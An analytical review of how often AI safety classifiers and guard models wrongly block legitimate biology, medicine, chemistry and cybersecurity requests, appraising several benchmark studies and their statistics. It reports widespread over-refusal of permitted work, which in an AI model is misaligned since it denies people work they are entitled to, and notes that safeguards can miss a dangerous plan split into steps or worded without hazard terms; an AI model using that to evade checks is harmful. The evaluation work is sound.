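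This agrees with the small exam probe from June, in which *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* recorded more blocks in school biology than in college medicine. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

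Questions about managing patients seem to have been blocked much less often. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested models on current Australian clinical policy. Fable 5 scored 82.2% in the July run, and the scoring software could not read only four of its replies. The list of unscored replies includes no blocks. A hospital that uses a model to look up guidelines and a medical school that uses it to teach biochemistry could therefore have seen very different block rates from the same classifier.

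PathVQA does not fit this pattern. The refused questions included both questions about disease processes and simple ones about what a slide shows, and the researchers found no feature common to them all.

### The rare-disease blocks

In RareBench, a model is given a patient's symptoms and must list ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Fable 5 refused all but seven cases, and every refusal returned the stop code and no text. The other three models attempted every case and put the correct disease first in 20.9% to 27.7% of them.

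Okonkwo and colleagues then tested whether the refusals depended on the wording of the prompt, the source of the case, symptoms linked to early death, the length of the symptom list, or whether the list described a disease mechanism or a clinical presentation.

To test whether the wording caused the refusals, the researchers removed the prompt's opening, which described the model as a clinical decision support system assisting a specialist physician. The neutral version listed the features and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses. In a pilot, Fable 5 still refused 23 of 25 cases. The researchers then reran all 1,115 refused cases with the neutral wording, and the model refused 1,011 of them again.

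They thought the source of a case best explained whether it was refused. RareBench draws on four collections, for which the paper reports refusal rates of 99.7%, 85.4%, 85.0% and 48.8%. The paper lists these as results for the original prompt, but they match the rerun. The collection sizes printed beside the rates add up to 1,115, the number of cases refused the first time. Applied to those sizes, the rates give exactly 1,011 refusals.

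| Collection | Refused with the original wording | Refused again with neutral wording | Answered with neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 622 (99.7%) | 2 |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 315 (85.4%) | 54 |
| MME | 40 | 34 (85.0%) | 6 |
| HMS | 82 | 40 (48.8%) | 42 |
| All | 1,115 | 1,011 (90.7%) | 104 |

The mistake changes what the rates mean. With the original wording, Fable 5 refused all but at most seven cases across the four collections, so it must have refused at least 92% of the HMS cases. The large differences between collections appeared only after the wording changed. The paper says wording was "mostly ruled out" as an explanation. That is fair on average but misleading for HMS, because neutral wording prevented refusal in about half of the HMS cases, compared with two of 624 in RAMEDIS.

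Random variation is unlikely to explain the 104 recovered cases. If the classifier's verdicts changed that often by chance, far more than seven cases should have passed the classifier the first time. However, Anthropic could have adjusted the classifier between the two runs, and the researchers did not repeat the original prompt to check.

The refused RAMEDIS cases that the researchers read were mostly severe metabolic disorders of childhood, such as phenylketonuria. The answered HMS cases were mostly autoimmune diseases of adults, such as lupus. The symptom lists for metabolic disorders may name more chemicals and enzymes and so read more like biochemistry, though nobody has tested this. If so, the rare-disease blocks would be related to the refusals on basic science.

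Okonkwo and colleagues reject such a connection because Fable 5 refused 100.0% of the lists that emphasized mechanism and 99.4% of those that emphasized presentation. But when a model refuses nearly everything, no feature of the cases can change the rate much. The same comparison on the rerun, which produced 104 answers, would have been much more informative.

The test of symptoms linked to early death has the same weakness. Fable 5 refused all 621 cases with such a symptom and 98.6% of the 501 without one, and the researchers call the symptoms "ruled out" as an explanation. Yet all seven cases it did not refuse were in the group without such symptoms, which would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The difference could still come from the source of the cases rather than from the symptoms. The researchers tested the length of the list by comparing the 23 refused cases in the pilot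 with the two answered ones, but two cases are too few to rule out length as an explanation.

The paper also describes three cases of Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, all from LIRICAL. Fable 5 answered two and refused one. Okonkwo and colleagues correctly conclude that neither the disease nor the source of the case fully determines the outcome. Outcomes can differ because a classifier that reads the request has only the symptoms, not the diagnosis, and patients with the same disease can have quite different symptoms.

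### Why an outside test cannot identify the safeguard

On the text questions in MedXpertQA, 266 of the 305 refusals contained no text, which suggests that a classifier stopped those requests before the model wrote anything. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning, as one would expect if an output classifier had cut the answers off. But the stop code alone cannot confirm either explanation, and the researchers do not list the classifier's category among the fields they recorded.

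Anthropic had advertised that Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests, but Okonkwo and colleagues looked for this fallback and did not find it. In all 1,945 refusals, the API named Fable 5 as the model that had responded. They treat this as a departure from the documentation. A simpler explanation is that fallback was not turned on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the API refused flagged requests outright unless the developer had turned fallback on, and Anthropic's help page on automatic switching lists its own apps, such as Claude on the web and Claude Code. Okonkwo and colleagues do not mention turning fallback on, so the lack of it is weak evidence of which safeguard acted.

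Okonkwo and colleagues suggest that either the biology classifier was blocking content far outside its documented purpose, or a safeguard that Anthropic had not described was blocking it. The blocks may also have been intended, since fallback applied to all of biology according to the launch guide by Bricken and colleagues.

The researchers also contrast their rates with Anthropic's statement that safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Both can be true, because rare-disease questions are probably too small a share of all traffic to noticeably affect that average.

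### Automated research

Scientists increasingly work with agents that read data files and run code. In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) gave Fable 5 and eight other models 203 tasks built from public life-science data. Each task required the agent to analyze data, propose a hypothesis, or find a fault in a dataset, such as contamination in RNA measurements. The other eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could be scored on all 203 tasks, while Fable 5 completed 108 of the 181 fault-finding and analysis tasks and 2 of the 22 hypothesis tasks.

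Whether Fable 5 completed a task depended more on the task's subject than on its difficulty. It completed none of the ten tasks that involved checking protein data, although these were fairly easy for the other models. It completed all four tasks that involved linking predicted gene activity to disease, although these were hard for the other models. Of the 32 families of related analyses, Fable 5 completed every task in 16, none in 12, and some but not all in only 4.

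A classifier that reacts to a topic could produce this pattern, but the test procedure may have exaggerated it. Huang and colleagues did not send Fable 5 some of the tasks because their rule was to stop testing after a refusal. The 73 data and analysis tasks without a result are therefore an upper limit on refusals. The paper does not give the dates of the runs, so they may have taken place before or after the August update.

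The researchers also estimated how well fallback would work by using Opus 5's answers wherever Fable 5 had none. The combination scored 74.9 out of 100, while Opus 5 alone scored 75.6. For this kind of work, a laboratory would have gained nothing by choosing Fable 5, the more capable model. Huang and colleagues have applied to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified research organizations access under different safeguard settings. Repeating the same tasks under those settings would provide good evidence of how many refusals came from the classifier.

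Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of earlier models and agent software. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks, and between 1% and 62% of tasks with a hazard hidden in a data file. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, so its Youden's J (here, the refusal rate on hazardous tasks minus the rate on routine tasks) was negative. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. The researchers conclude that the safeguards respond to the wording of a request and miss the biology in the files.

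That conclusion is plausible, but the test's design biased the results toward it. The routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen", while the hazardous tasks were deliberately written without them. The same classifiers would probably do better on ordinary traffic, where dangerous requests may well contain such words. The result is most relevant to attackers who know to leave any mention of the hazard out of their prompts.

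Wintermute and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks rose from 4% to 20%, while OpenAI's filter blocked about 40% under either instruction. Rewording a prompt may therefore change the model's decision without affecting the filter's.

### Protocols and laboratory robots

Refusals can differ sharply between two steps of the same procedure. Gibson assembly is a standard method for joining pieces of DNA into a longer sequence. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write code for a laboratory robot to carry out the method, and only GPT-5.4 ever refused. They also asked the models to design the DNA pieces to be joined. Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each refused more than half of those requests.

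Molecular biologists routinely design such pieces, but someone could also use the method to order a dangerous sequence in harmless-looking parts. Liu and colleagues therefore do not treat the design refusals simply as errors, and they suggest tiered access to both abilities, depending on the user. Their counts combine blocks by the provider with refusals by the agent.

The refusals in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) are even weaker examples of false positives. The test's nine tasks together lead an agent through redesigning a protein from a virus that infects humans to enhance its harmful properties. Seven of the 15 models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, refused every task in all ten runs. Weidener and colleagues cite the result as three of six models, presumably from an earlier version of the study.

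Some of the nine tasks, such as finding a protein's structure in a public database, would be harmless on their own. But the published prompt for that task also states the overall goal, so it would be reasonable for a classifier that reads the whole prompt to block it. More worryingly, xAI's Grok 4 refused to write the overall plan in all ten runs but attempted the eight individual steps, refusing only one run of one step. A safeguard can therefore recognize a dangerous plan but miss it when it is divided into steps.

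*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screen for plans to write new DNA into a genome. The screen refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If the plans were independent, the true false-positive rate would be below about 1.03% with 95% confidence. However, they were not fully independent, because the developers made them from fixed templates by varying the gene location, inserted DNA and cell type. The developers also found and corrected false refusals caused by two phrasings outside the test set. Free-text questions from a laboratory would vary much more than these plans.

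None of these tests reports a separate rate for troubleshooting questions, in which a scientist describes a failed experiment and asks what went wrong. This is a serious gap because such questions are common in laboratories and naturally include the details that a biology classifier screens for.

### Chemistry

Chemistry has better measurements of how models handle harmless requests. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked 11 models how to make molecules, 50 of them benign and the rest ranging from substances banned in sport to chemical weapons. They identified each molecule in four ways: by common name, registry number and two text codes for its structure. The three work for Onepot AI, a company that automates chemistry. They call refusals a potentially "nontrivial barrier" to work in chemistry and biology, but the remark is anecdotal, and they give no example from their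 own laboratory.

The published refusal rates leave out answers in which the model began to help and then stopped, so the table below adds them. The combined figures are approximate because the published rates are averages over the four ways of naming a molecule. Each range covers low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Benign molecules refused outright | Refused or cut off partway |
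|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 92–96% | 93–97% |
| Fable 5 | 26–39% | 42–50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3–7% | 13–23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5–8% | 6–12% |
| Opus 5 | 0% | 0% |

The correction matters most for Fable 5. The share of benign requests that did not get a complete answer fell from about 50% at low effort to 42% at high effort. Outright refusals rose from 26% to 39%, but partial answers, which are of little use to a chemist who needs a full synthesis, fell from 32% to 5%.

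Opus 5 made no errors on benign molecules, but at high effort it refused only about a third of the controlled and dangerous targets, while Fable 5 refused 94%. GPT-5.5 refused 85% of those targets and made far fewer errors on benign molecules than Fable 5. GPT-5.5 did less well on designer drugs, many of which are slightly altered versions of controlled drugs. Wang and colleagues suspect that it relies more on recognizing famous molecules than on assessing their risk.

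The same study tested each model on 800 simple questions about molecules, such as how many rings a structure contains or how much it weighs. Fable 5 refused 38 of them at low effort, 60 at medium and 75 at high. Most of the refusals concerned biologics, the large molecules that usually come from living cells. On questions about biologics, its accuracy at high effort was 60%, compared with 95% when Opus 5 answered the refused questions. Counting the rings in a molecule gives a weapons maker almost no help, so these refusals are among the clearest false positives in any of the tests.

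Refusals also rose with reasoning effort, a setting that should not affect a classifier that reads only the request. Some of the refusals therefore probably depended on text that the model produced while working on the problem, or came from the model itself.

### Results after the August update

Nobody seems to have repeated Okonkwo and colleagues' tests since the August update, either on Fable 5 or on newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The rates from those tests are therefore not estimates for current products.

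A later result shows that specialist medicine can still trigger a classifier, in this case one for cyber content. *MedPhysBench*, published in November 2026, tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 300 routine calculations from medical physics, the field that plans and measures radiation treatment. The provider blocked 15 of them (5%) with a notice about "violative cyber content", though none had anything to do with breaking into computers. The blocked calculations included the thickness of material that halves a beam's strength and the dose around an implanted radioactive source. No other model in the test declined a calculation.

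Another 11 answers stopped early without a result, and the researchers could not tell whether the filter was responsible. They sent 23 of the affected calculations again. The provider blocked 14, another 8 stopped early, and only one produced an answer, so a medical physicist who tried again would almost always have failed again. The failures came from only four types of calculation, so the 5% rate could be much higher or lower in a clinic that uses a different mix. A tester who saved only the biology flags would have missed all 15 blocks.

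## What tests show in security, embedded hardware and compilers

Radiation calculations are far from anything a cyber classifier is supposed to stop. In 2026, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers on Fable 5 should and should not block. The list sorts cybersecurity work into four categories, mainly by how much an activity helps attackers compared with defenders.

The classifiers are meant to block all prohibited uses, which help attackers far more than defenders or can do very great harm. They are also meant to block high-risk dual-use work, even though security professionals do it every day, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts. Low-risk dual-use work mostly serves defense. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks "a large fraction" of them as a safety margin, which is much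 larger than in any earlier launch. The classifiers are not meant to block benign work, but the safety margin catches some of it.

| Job | Category | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Benign | Allowed |
| Reverse engineering malware to see how it works | Benign | Allowed |
| Testing an encryption protocol such as TLS for research | Low-risk dual use | Sometimes blocked |
| Finding a vulnerability that other models or tools can already find | Low-risk dual use | Sometimes blocked |
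| Testing the security of an industrial controller | High-risk dual use | Blocked |
| Exploiting a phone's baseband, the part that runs its radio | High-risk dual use | Blocked |
| Turning a memory error into a working exploit | High-risk dual use | Blocked |
| Writing a bootkit, malware that loads before the operating system | Prohibited | Blocked |
| Making a hardware-level implant, a malicious addition to a device | Prohibited | Blocked |

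### Where firmware and compiler work comes close to a line

The list does not include extracting firmware, connecting to a debug port, fuzzing or compilers. A classifier has to infer which category each belongs to, and ordinary work falls on both sides of several category boundaries.

Reverse engineering malware is benign, but debugging it is prohibited. The prohibition is presumably aimed at people trying to get their own malware to work, but analysts also run malware in a debugger to learn what it does. A request to explain why a piece of disassembled malware crashes could come from either group.

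Firmware engineers have a similar problem with bootloaders, the first programs a device runs. A bootloader checks signatures and sets up memory before the operating system starts, and a bootkit interferes with the same steps. The engineer with the faulty medical pump is debugging, but the list also prohibits digitally manipulating medical devices. A short request to change the pump motor's timing may not show whether the user wants to repair the device or sabotage it.

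Installing a patch on an industrial controller is benign, but checking whether an attacker could get around the patch is a security assessment, which the classifiers should block. One person might do both in the same week. Compiler developers make a similar move from benign work to security assessment when they go from asking why a crash corrupts memory to asking whether an attacker could control what the program writes there.

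The line between low-risk and high-risk help with finding vulnerabilities also moves over time. Finding a vulnerability is low-risk if other widely available models could do it and high-risk otherwise, and the request itself does not show which is the case. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, illustrates the same principle with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common logging library. Help in finding the flaw would have given attackers a real advantage in December 2021, but it gives them none now that every scanner detects it. People labeling training examples would have little basis for such a judgment about an obscure operating system that runs on a few thousand controllers.

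Small differences in context can also change the right decision. For *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), security practitioners and AI safety experts wrote prompts and looked for pairs that seemed alike but plausibly deserved different outcomes. Some pairs differed only in their opening text or in the operating system. The experts arrived at five factors for deciding when to refuse: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how risky the attack is, how technically complex the request is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users would ask. The last factor could work against specialist fields, because legitimate users seldom ask about a rare processor.

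### Refusals in a student defense competition

Real requests from defenders are hard to obtain. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%, for an overall rate of 12.2%.

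| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorization | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorization | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making a system more difficult to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues conclude that vocabulary drives refusals. They sorted requests by whether they contained any of 11 attack words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". They call the two groups "semantically equivalent" but did not match them. A student who writes "exploit" is probably asking for help with a different task from one who writes "firewall", so the difference in refusals could come from the task as well as the word. The appendix introduces a test meant to remove attack words from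 refused requests, but the rewriting instruction printed there is to remove only statements of authorization and keep the attack words.

The published rates also imply that only about 118 of the 2,390 requests contained any of the 11 attack words, and that the models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 refusals, nearly nine in ten of the total, were of requests with none of these words. Attack words may well make a refusal more likely, but they cannot account for most of the refusals in this study.

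The evidence on authorization is somewhat better. When the researchers removed phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) from requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This comparison keeps the task roughly constant, but the drop is only about ten requests. The paper also describes rewriting requests that the models had already refused. If the researchers retested only those, random variation alone would have lowered the count, and retesting the original wording would have shown by how much. The highest rate in the paper, 50.0% for requests with both attack vocabulary and a statement of authorization, appears to come from five refusals in ten requests, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 24% to 76%.

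The 43.8% refusal rate for system hardening may be just as uncertain. The paper gives no counts for individual tasks, and the rate could come from as few as 7 refusals in 16 requests.

Another problem is that the software used to detect refusals may have counted too many, particularly in malware analysis. It searched each answer for set phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", and a helpful answer about a suspicious file could easily contain either one.

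Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The software had marked 50% of these as refusals, and the majority of the three marked 35%. Since the two methods agreed on 80% of the answers, the researchers must have confirmed 65 of the 100 refusals the software had marked and found 5 that it missed. The software marked only 12.2% of the full set as refusals, so answers marked as helpful were far more common there than in the sample. If the same error rates held, correcting the full set would remove about 102 false refusals and add about 105 missed ones. The overall rate would hardly change, so the sample does not support Campbell and colleagues' conclusion that their rates are upper bounds for the full set. The rates for individual tasks could still be wrong.

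### Predicting refusals from meaning

Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models had refused. One classifier used each request's embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Another used only whether the request contained attack words and whether it contained statements of authorization.

The comparison used AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUC equals the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen refused request higher than a randomly chosen answered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The classifier using embeddings reached 0.827, the one using words and authorization reached 0.572, and task category alone gave 0.569.

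The researchers conclude that the models respond to how closely a request resembles harmful content, rather than to particular words. The embedding result fits that explanation. Refused requests also tended to resemble one another. On average, refusals made up 32.7% of the ten requests most similar to a refused one, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to an answered one.

The low score for words is much weaker evidence, because a word that appears in few requests cannot predict many refusals. The AUC of a single yes-or-no feature is (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2. Attack words appeared in about 12.4% of refused requests and 3.9% of answered ones, so their AUC is only 0.54. It would be almost this low even if the words themselves had caused every refusal of a request that contained them.

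An embedding also reflects a request's subject, style and length. Teams in one competition probably asked many near-identical questions, so some test requests may have closely resembled training examples, which would raise the AUC. The analysis shows that refusals follow patterns in the requests' text, but it does not identify those patterns or show that similarity to harmful training examples explains them.

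### What the competition results mean for current systems

The study measured refusals by the models, so its rates are not estimates for any classifier. Campbell and colleagues also define a mistaken refusal differently from a developer, because they treat every request as legitimate if it came from an authorized competition. Their published example asks for a tool that scans every web application on a network and tries default passwords. Anthropic lists attacks on credentials as high-risk dual use, so under its policy Fable 5's classifier would be correct to block this request.

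Nobody appears to have repeated the competition test on current models, but *CT0* (2026) reports more recent refusal rates for a model built for cybersecurity. With its reasoning mode off, even this model refused 13% of 300 benign control prompts. It also refused 81% of 300 prompts from a collection of aggressive security requests. The researchers used software to label the refusals and settled disagreements by hand. The prompts are too different to compare the 13% with the competition's 12.2%.

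Fable 5 blocked no computer security questions in the small June exam test. That was correct under Anthropic's list, which classes education as benign. Nobody has published a similar test of Fable 5's classifier on everyday defensive work.

### Guard models on security and code

Guard models are easier to test because anyone can run them without a main model that might refuse first. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models and moderation services in eight fields, including cybersecurity and code generation. Language models wrote requests that broke specific rules. A language model then wrote a harmless version of each, changing as little as possible, for example by turning an attack into a question about defense.

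The table gives the share of requests that seven of the systems flagged. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalog of attack techniques. The last two columns give the results when the guard model read an answer along with the request.

| Guard model | Harmless, MITRE | Harmless, malware | Harmless, exploitation | Harmful, exploitation | Harmless, exploitation with answer | Harmful, exploitation with answer |
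|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 3.5% | 18.9% | 70.4% | 91.5% | 0.5% | 98.0% |
| Granite Guardian (5B) | 2.3% | 11.5% | 50.3% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| LLM Guard (using GPT-4o) | 2.1% | 10.0% | 49.3% | 83.9% | 32.2% | 90.5% |
| MDJudge 2 | 6.5% | 8.5% | 43.2% | 90.0% | 0.5% | 94.5% |
| WildGuard | 1.5% | 11.1% | 34.7% | 74.4% | 52.3% | 88.4% |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 29.7% | 74.9% | 1.0% | 87.4% |
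| LlamaGuard 3 (8B) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4.5% | 52.3% | 0.0% | 71.9% |

False-positive rates can differ so much between cybersecurity topics that a single rate for the field would hide most of the problem. LlamaGuard 4 flagged almost no harmless requests about malware or the MITRE techniques but nearly a third of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. Kang and colleagues conclude that guard models generally miss harmful requests more often than they flag harmless ones, but the first six models in the table all did the opposite on exploitation requests.

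Most of these models did much better when they were given the answer as well as the request. Granite Guardian (5B) went from flagging half of the harmless exploitation requests to flagging none, and it also caught more of the harmful ones. An answer about installing a patch makes it much clearer that the request was defensive. A laboratory that runs a guard model on requests alone could remove many false positives by giving it the answer too, though doing so raised WildGuard's false-positive rate from 34.7% to 52.3%.

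When the guard models read only the code request, most flagged few harmless requests in the insecure-code category, but they also caught few harmful ones. WildGuard flagged 1.1% of the harmless requests and 11.4% of the harmful ones. When LlamaGuard 4 also read the answer, its recall rose from 30.5% to 56.4%, but its false-positive rate rose from 4.9% to 28.3%.

These rates depend on how well the language model rewrote the harmful requests. It was told to keep the sensitive content but change the purpose to something like awareness or education. A request for exploit code "for training" could still be high-risk dual use under Anthropic's list, so a guard model that flagged it would not necessarily be wrong. Some of the published figures also look faulty. Each model's results for phishing are identical to its results for misuse of code interpreters, so at least one set is probably a copying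 error. ShieldGemma (2B) flagged every request about the MITRE techniques, harmful or harmless, and none about malware, which suggests a problem with the test setup.

### Activation probes on harmless security requests

In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues tested an activation probe on 750 harmless security requests from CyberSecEval, a set of tests from Meta, and on 3,217 harmless coding sessions from a separate collection. They compared it with three general language models used as classifiers. They set a looser threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations and a stricter one to flag at most 1%.

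| Classifier and threshold | Harmful security requests caught | Harmless security requests flagged | Harmless coding sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe, looser | 78.7% | 5.73% | 0.56% |
| Activation probe, stricter | 67.6% | 2.00% | 0.09% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, looser | 76.7% | 3.33% | 0.00% |
| Kimi K3, looser | 75.5% | 2.93% | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, looser | 74.8% | 2.27% | 0.09% |

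At the looser threshold, the probe flagged harmless security requests about ten times as often as ordinary coding sessions. The 95% Wilson intervals are 4.3% to 7.6% for the requests and 0.35% to 0.88% for the sessions. The real difference is probably larger, because a session can contain many requests and the longest ran to about a million tokens (the word fragments a model reads), any of which could trigger a false alarm.

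The language models did better than the probe on single security requests. At false-positive rates of about 2%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash caught 74.8% of the harmful requests and the probe caught 67.6%. The result was the opposite on long agent conversations, where the probe caught far more harmful passages than Kimi K3. Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on such conversations, so a short question from an engineer may be less like its training data. The comparison on coding sessions is less direct, because the language models scored each session as a whole, with separate thresholds.

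Kramár and colleagues also trained and tested their Gemini probes on "hard negatives", harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones, but did not use them to set the threshold. The harmless data for that step was unrelated to cybersecurity and included user traffic and prompts written for other purposes. False positives on this data counted most heavily in the choice of threshold. The researchers deliberately kept the validation and test data different, which makes the test more demanding. In a deployed system, however, a threshold chosen this way would not change even if the probe flagged most defensive security work.

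The two-stage system uses a language model to classify only the requests with intermediate probe scores. When about 8% of requests went to the language model, the combined system had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide. But if the probe gives a harmless firmware request a very high score, the system flags it without a second check.

### The case of "unsafe" Rust

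Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects code that could misuse memory. The compiler cannot check some necessary operations, such as writing to a hardware register at a fixed address. Programmers put these in a block marked "unsafe" to tell the compiler that they have checked the code themselves. Firmware and operating systems written in Rust almost always need such blocks.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, found that the Rust keyword "unsafe" can lead some models to refuse a request. They generated more than 300,000 prompts that forced a choice between two values, such as following instructions and avoiding harm, and looked for those on which 12 leading models disagreed. In one, a user asked for a short piece of Rust code with "unsafe" types. The larger models refused, while the smaller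 ones treated the request as ordinary programming and answered.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that more safety training made the larger models refuse too broadly. That is plausible, since a model could learn to associate the word "unsafe" with harm, but they did not test this explanation. They found the case by searching for disagreement, so it does not show how often models refuse such requests. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the refusals came from the models rather than a separate cyber classifier.

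*False Positives*, an article on the trade site it-daily.net, relays developers' reports that Fable 5 blocked requests or fell back to an older Opus model when a prompt or project file contained "security", "vulnerable", "unsafe" or "hook". A hook is code that intercepts a call to another function, and both debuggers and spyware use hooks. The reports mainly concern low-level work in C, C++ and Rust. In one reported case, a request to find unused lines in source code triggered the switch to Opus.

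Searching for unused lines of code is harmless, so that block would be a false positive even under Anthropic's rules. Anthropic also lists translating code into more secure languages as benign. Moving C code to Rust is a common example, and the first version often contains many sections marked `unsafe`. However, the article gives no counts, and the developers' reports cannot show that the words caused the blocks.

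### Firmware, chip design, fuzzing and compiler testing

No safety classifier appears to have a published false-positive rate for firmware, chip design, fuzzing or compiler testing. The closest measurement of a deployed cyber classifier in a specialist field comes from medical physics, where the classifier blocked 5% of calculations on Fable 5.1. That result is weak evidence of how it treats a memory dump or a compiler crash.

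Chip design has a dedicated test, *HarmChip* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026), but it covers only harmful requests. The researchers gave 16 models hostile requests phrased as ordinary engineering work, and many complied. *HarmChip* also asserts that safeguards block legitimate engineers who mention "Trojan insertion" (hiding a malicious circuit in a chip) or "side-channel analysis" (studying how a chip leaks secrets through its power use or timing). But it reports no results on harmless requests, so it provides no evidence of how often this happens.

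Flag rates for general programming don't show how a classifier performs in a small specialist field, because that field barely affects the overall rate. Alfano and colleagues' probe could have flagged 16 of 32 firmware sessions and still had an overall rate of no more than 0.56% on the 3,217 coding sessions. The code requests in *POLY-GUARD* don't show this either, because they concern biased and insecure code.

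For fuzzing, the public evidence consists of anecdotes such as the blog post about cybersecurity warnings in OpenAI's coding tool. Under Anthropic's list, fuzzing a compiler to fix its crashes could count as debugging, which is benign, or as finding vulnerabilities, which is low-risk or high-risk depending on what other models can do. Until a developer says which category applies, even a tester who carefully counts the warnings or blocks on fuzz harnesses cannot tell which are errors.

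## Finding out why a classifier misfires

A classifier may flag a harmless request because its written policy covers the request, because it reacts to a single word, or because it learned from mislabeled training examples. Each cause needs a different fix. For example, adding firmware examples to the training data will not help if the policy requires flagging firmware work.

Anyone who can send requests to a system can compare its flags with the policy, change one term in a request, or try harmless topics close to the blocked one. Other tests require the training data or the classifier itself, which usually only the developer has. Some guard models, such as WildGuard, have public training data.

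### Flags that the policy intends

The easiest test is to record which policy rule covers each flag. The June exam probe shows why this should come first. Anthropic had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so even a classifier that perfectly distinguished a mention of biology from research biology would have blocked school biology. Yet the probe's write-up, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, concluded that the classifier did not seem to make this distinction.

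It is harder to explain this way why the same probe's chemistry question about how many phases can exist at equilibrium in a three-component mixture was blocked. That is physical chemistry, which the launch guide's broad statement about biology does not cover, and Anthropic's older sample rules allowed college chemistry homework. The block points to either a fault in the classifier or a safety margin wide enough to catch questions far from anything dangerous.

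Outsiders can rarely tell a classifier's safety margin from a fault, because companies do not publish where the margin ends. A developer can check the classifier's scores. If the margin comes from a low threshold, requests inside it should score just above that threshold, so a score of 0.99 on an unrelated question suggests a fault.

When the policy causes the misfires, the remedy is to rewrite it. Anthropic revised its classifier constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on newly produced data. It then checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic says the new classifier is also better at telling benign queries from dual-use ones, so the 85% drop in biology fallbacks reflects both a narrower policy and a more accurate classifier. Scoring the old and new classifiers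 on the same requests, with each request labeled under both policies, would separate the two effects.

### Vocabulary that stands in for harm

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In its simplest example, a network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learns the positions instead of the shapes. It passes a test on new pictures with the same layout but does no better than guessing when the positions change.

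A test set drawn from the same source as the training data cannot show whether a classifier has learned the intended rule or an accidental pattern, because both give the right answer on it. Geirhos and colleagues add that a larger dataset rarely removes the problem, since the same accidental pattern usually appears throughout the data.

In safety classifiers, the accidental pattern is often vocabulary. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for words that go with one label in a guard model's training data. They scored each word w and label y with local mutual information:

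LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

The first factor is how often the word and label occur together. The logarithm is positive if the label is more common among examples with the word than among all examples. A word therefore scores high only if it is both frequent and strongly associated with the label.

In WildGuard's training data, the five items most strongly tied to the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Harmful examples tended to be commands that began with words such as "Write" or "Generate". This could matter for specialists, because an engineer who types "generate a test harness for this parser" is phrasing the request like the harmful examples. Nobody seems to have measured how much that raises the score.

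The researchers then made meaningless strings from words drawn at random from the 100 most closely tied to harm. WildGuard and another guard model, NemoGuard, generally flagged these strings more often than strings of random words, and more often as the strings got longer. Words alone can therefore trigger a flag, but this test does not measure how often they determine the result for a real request.

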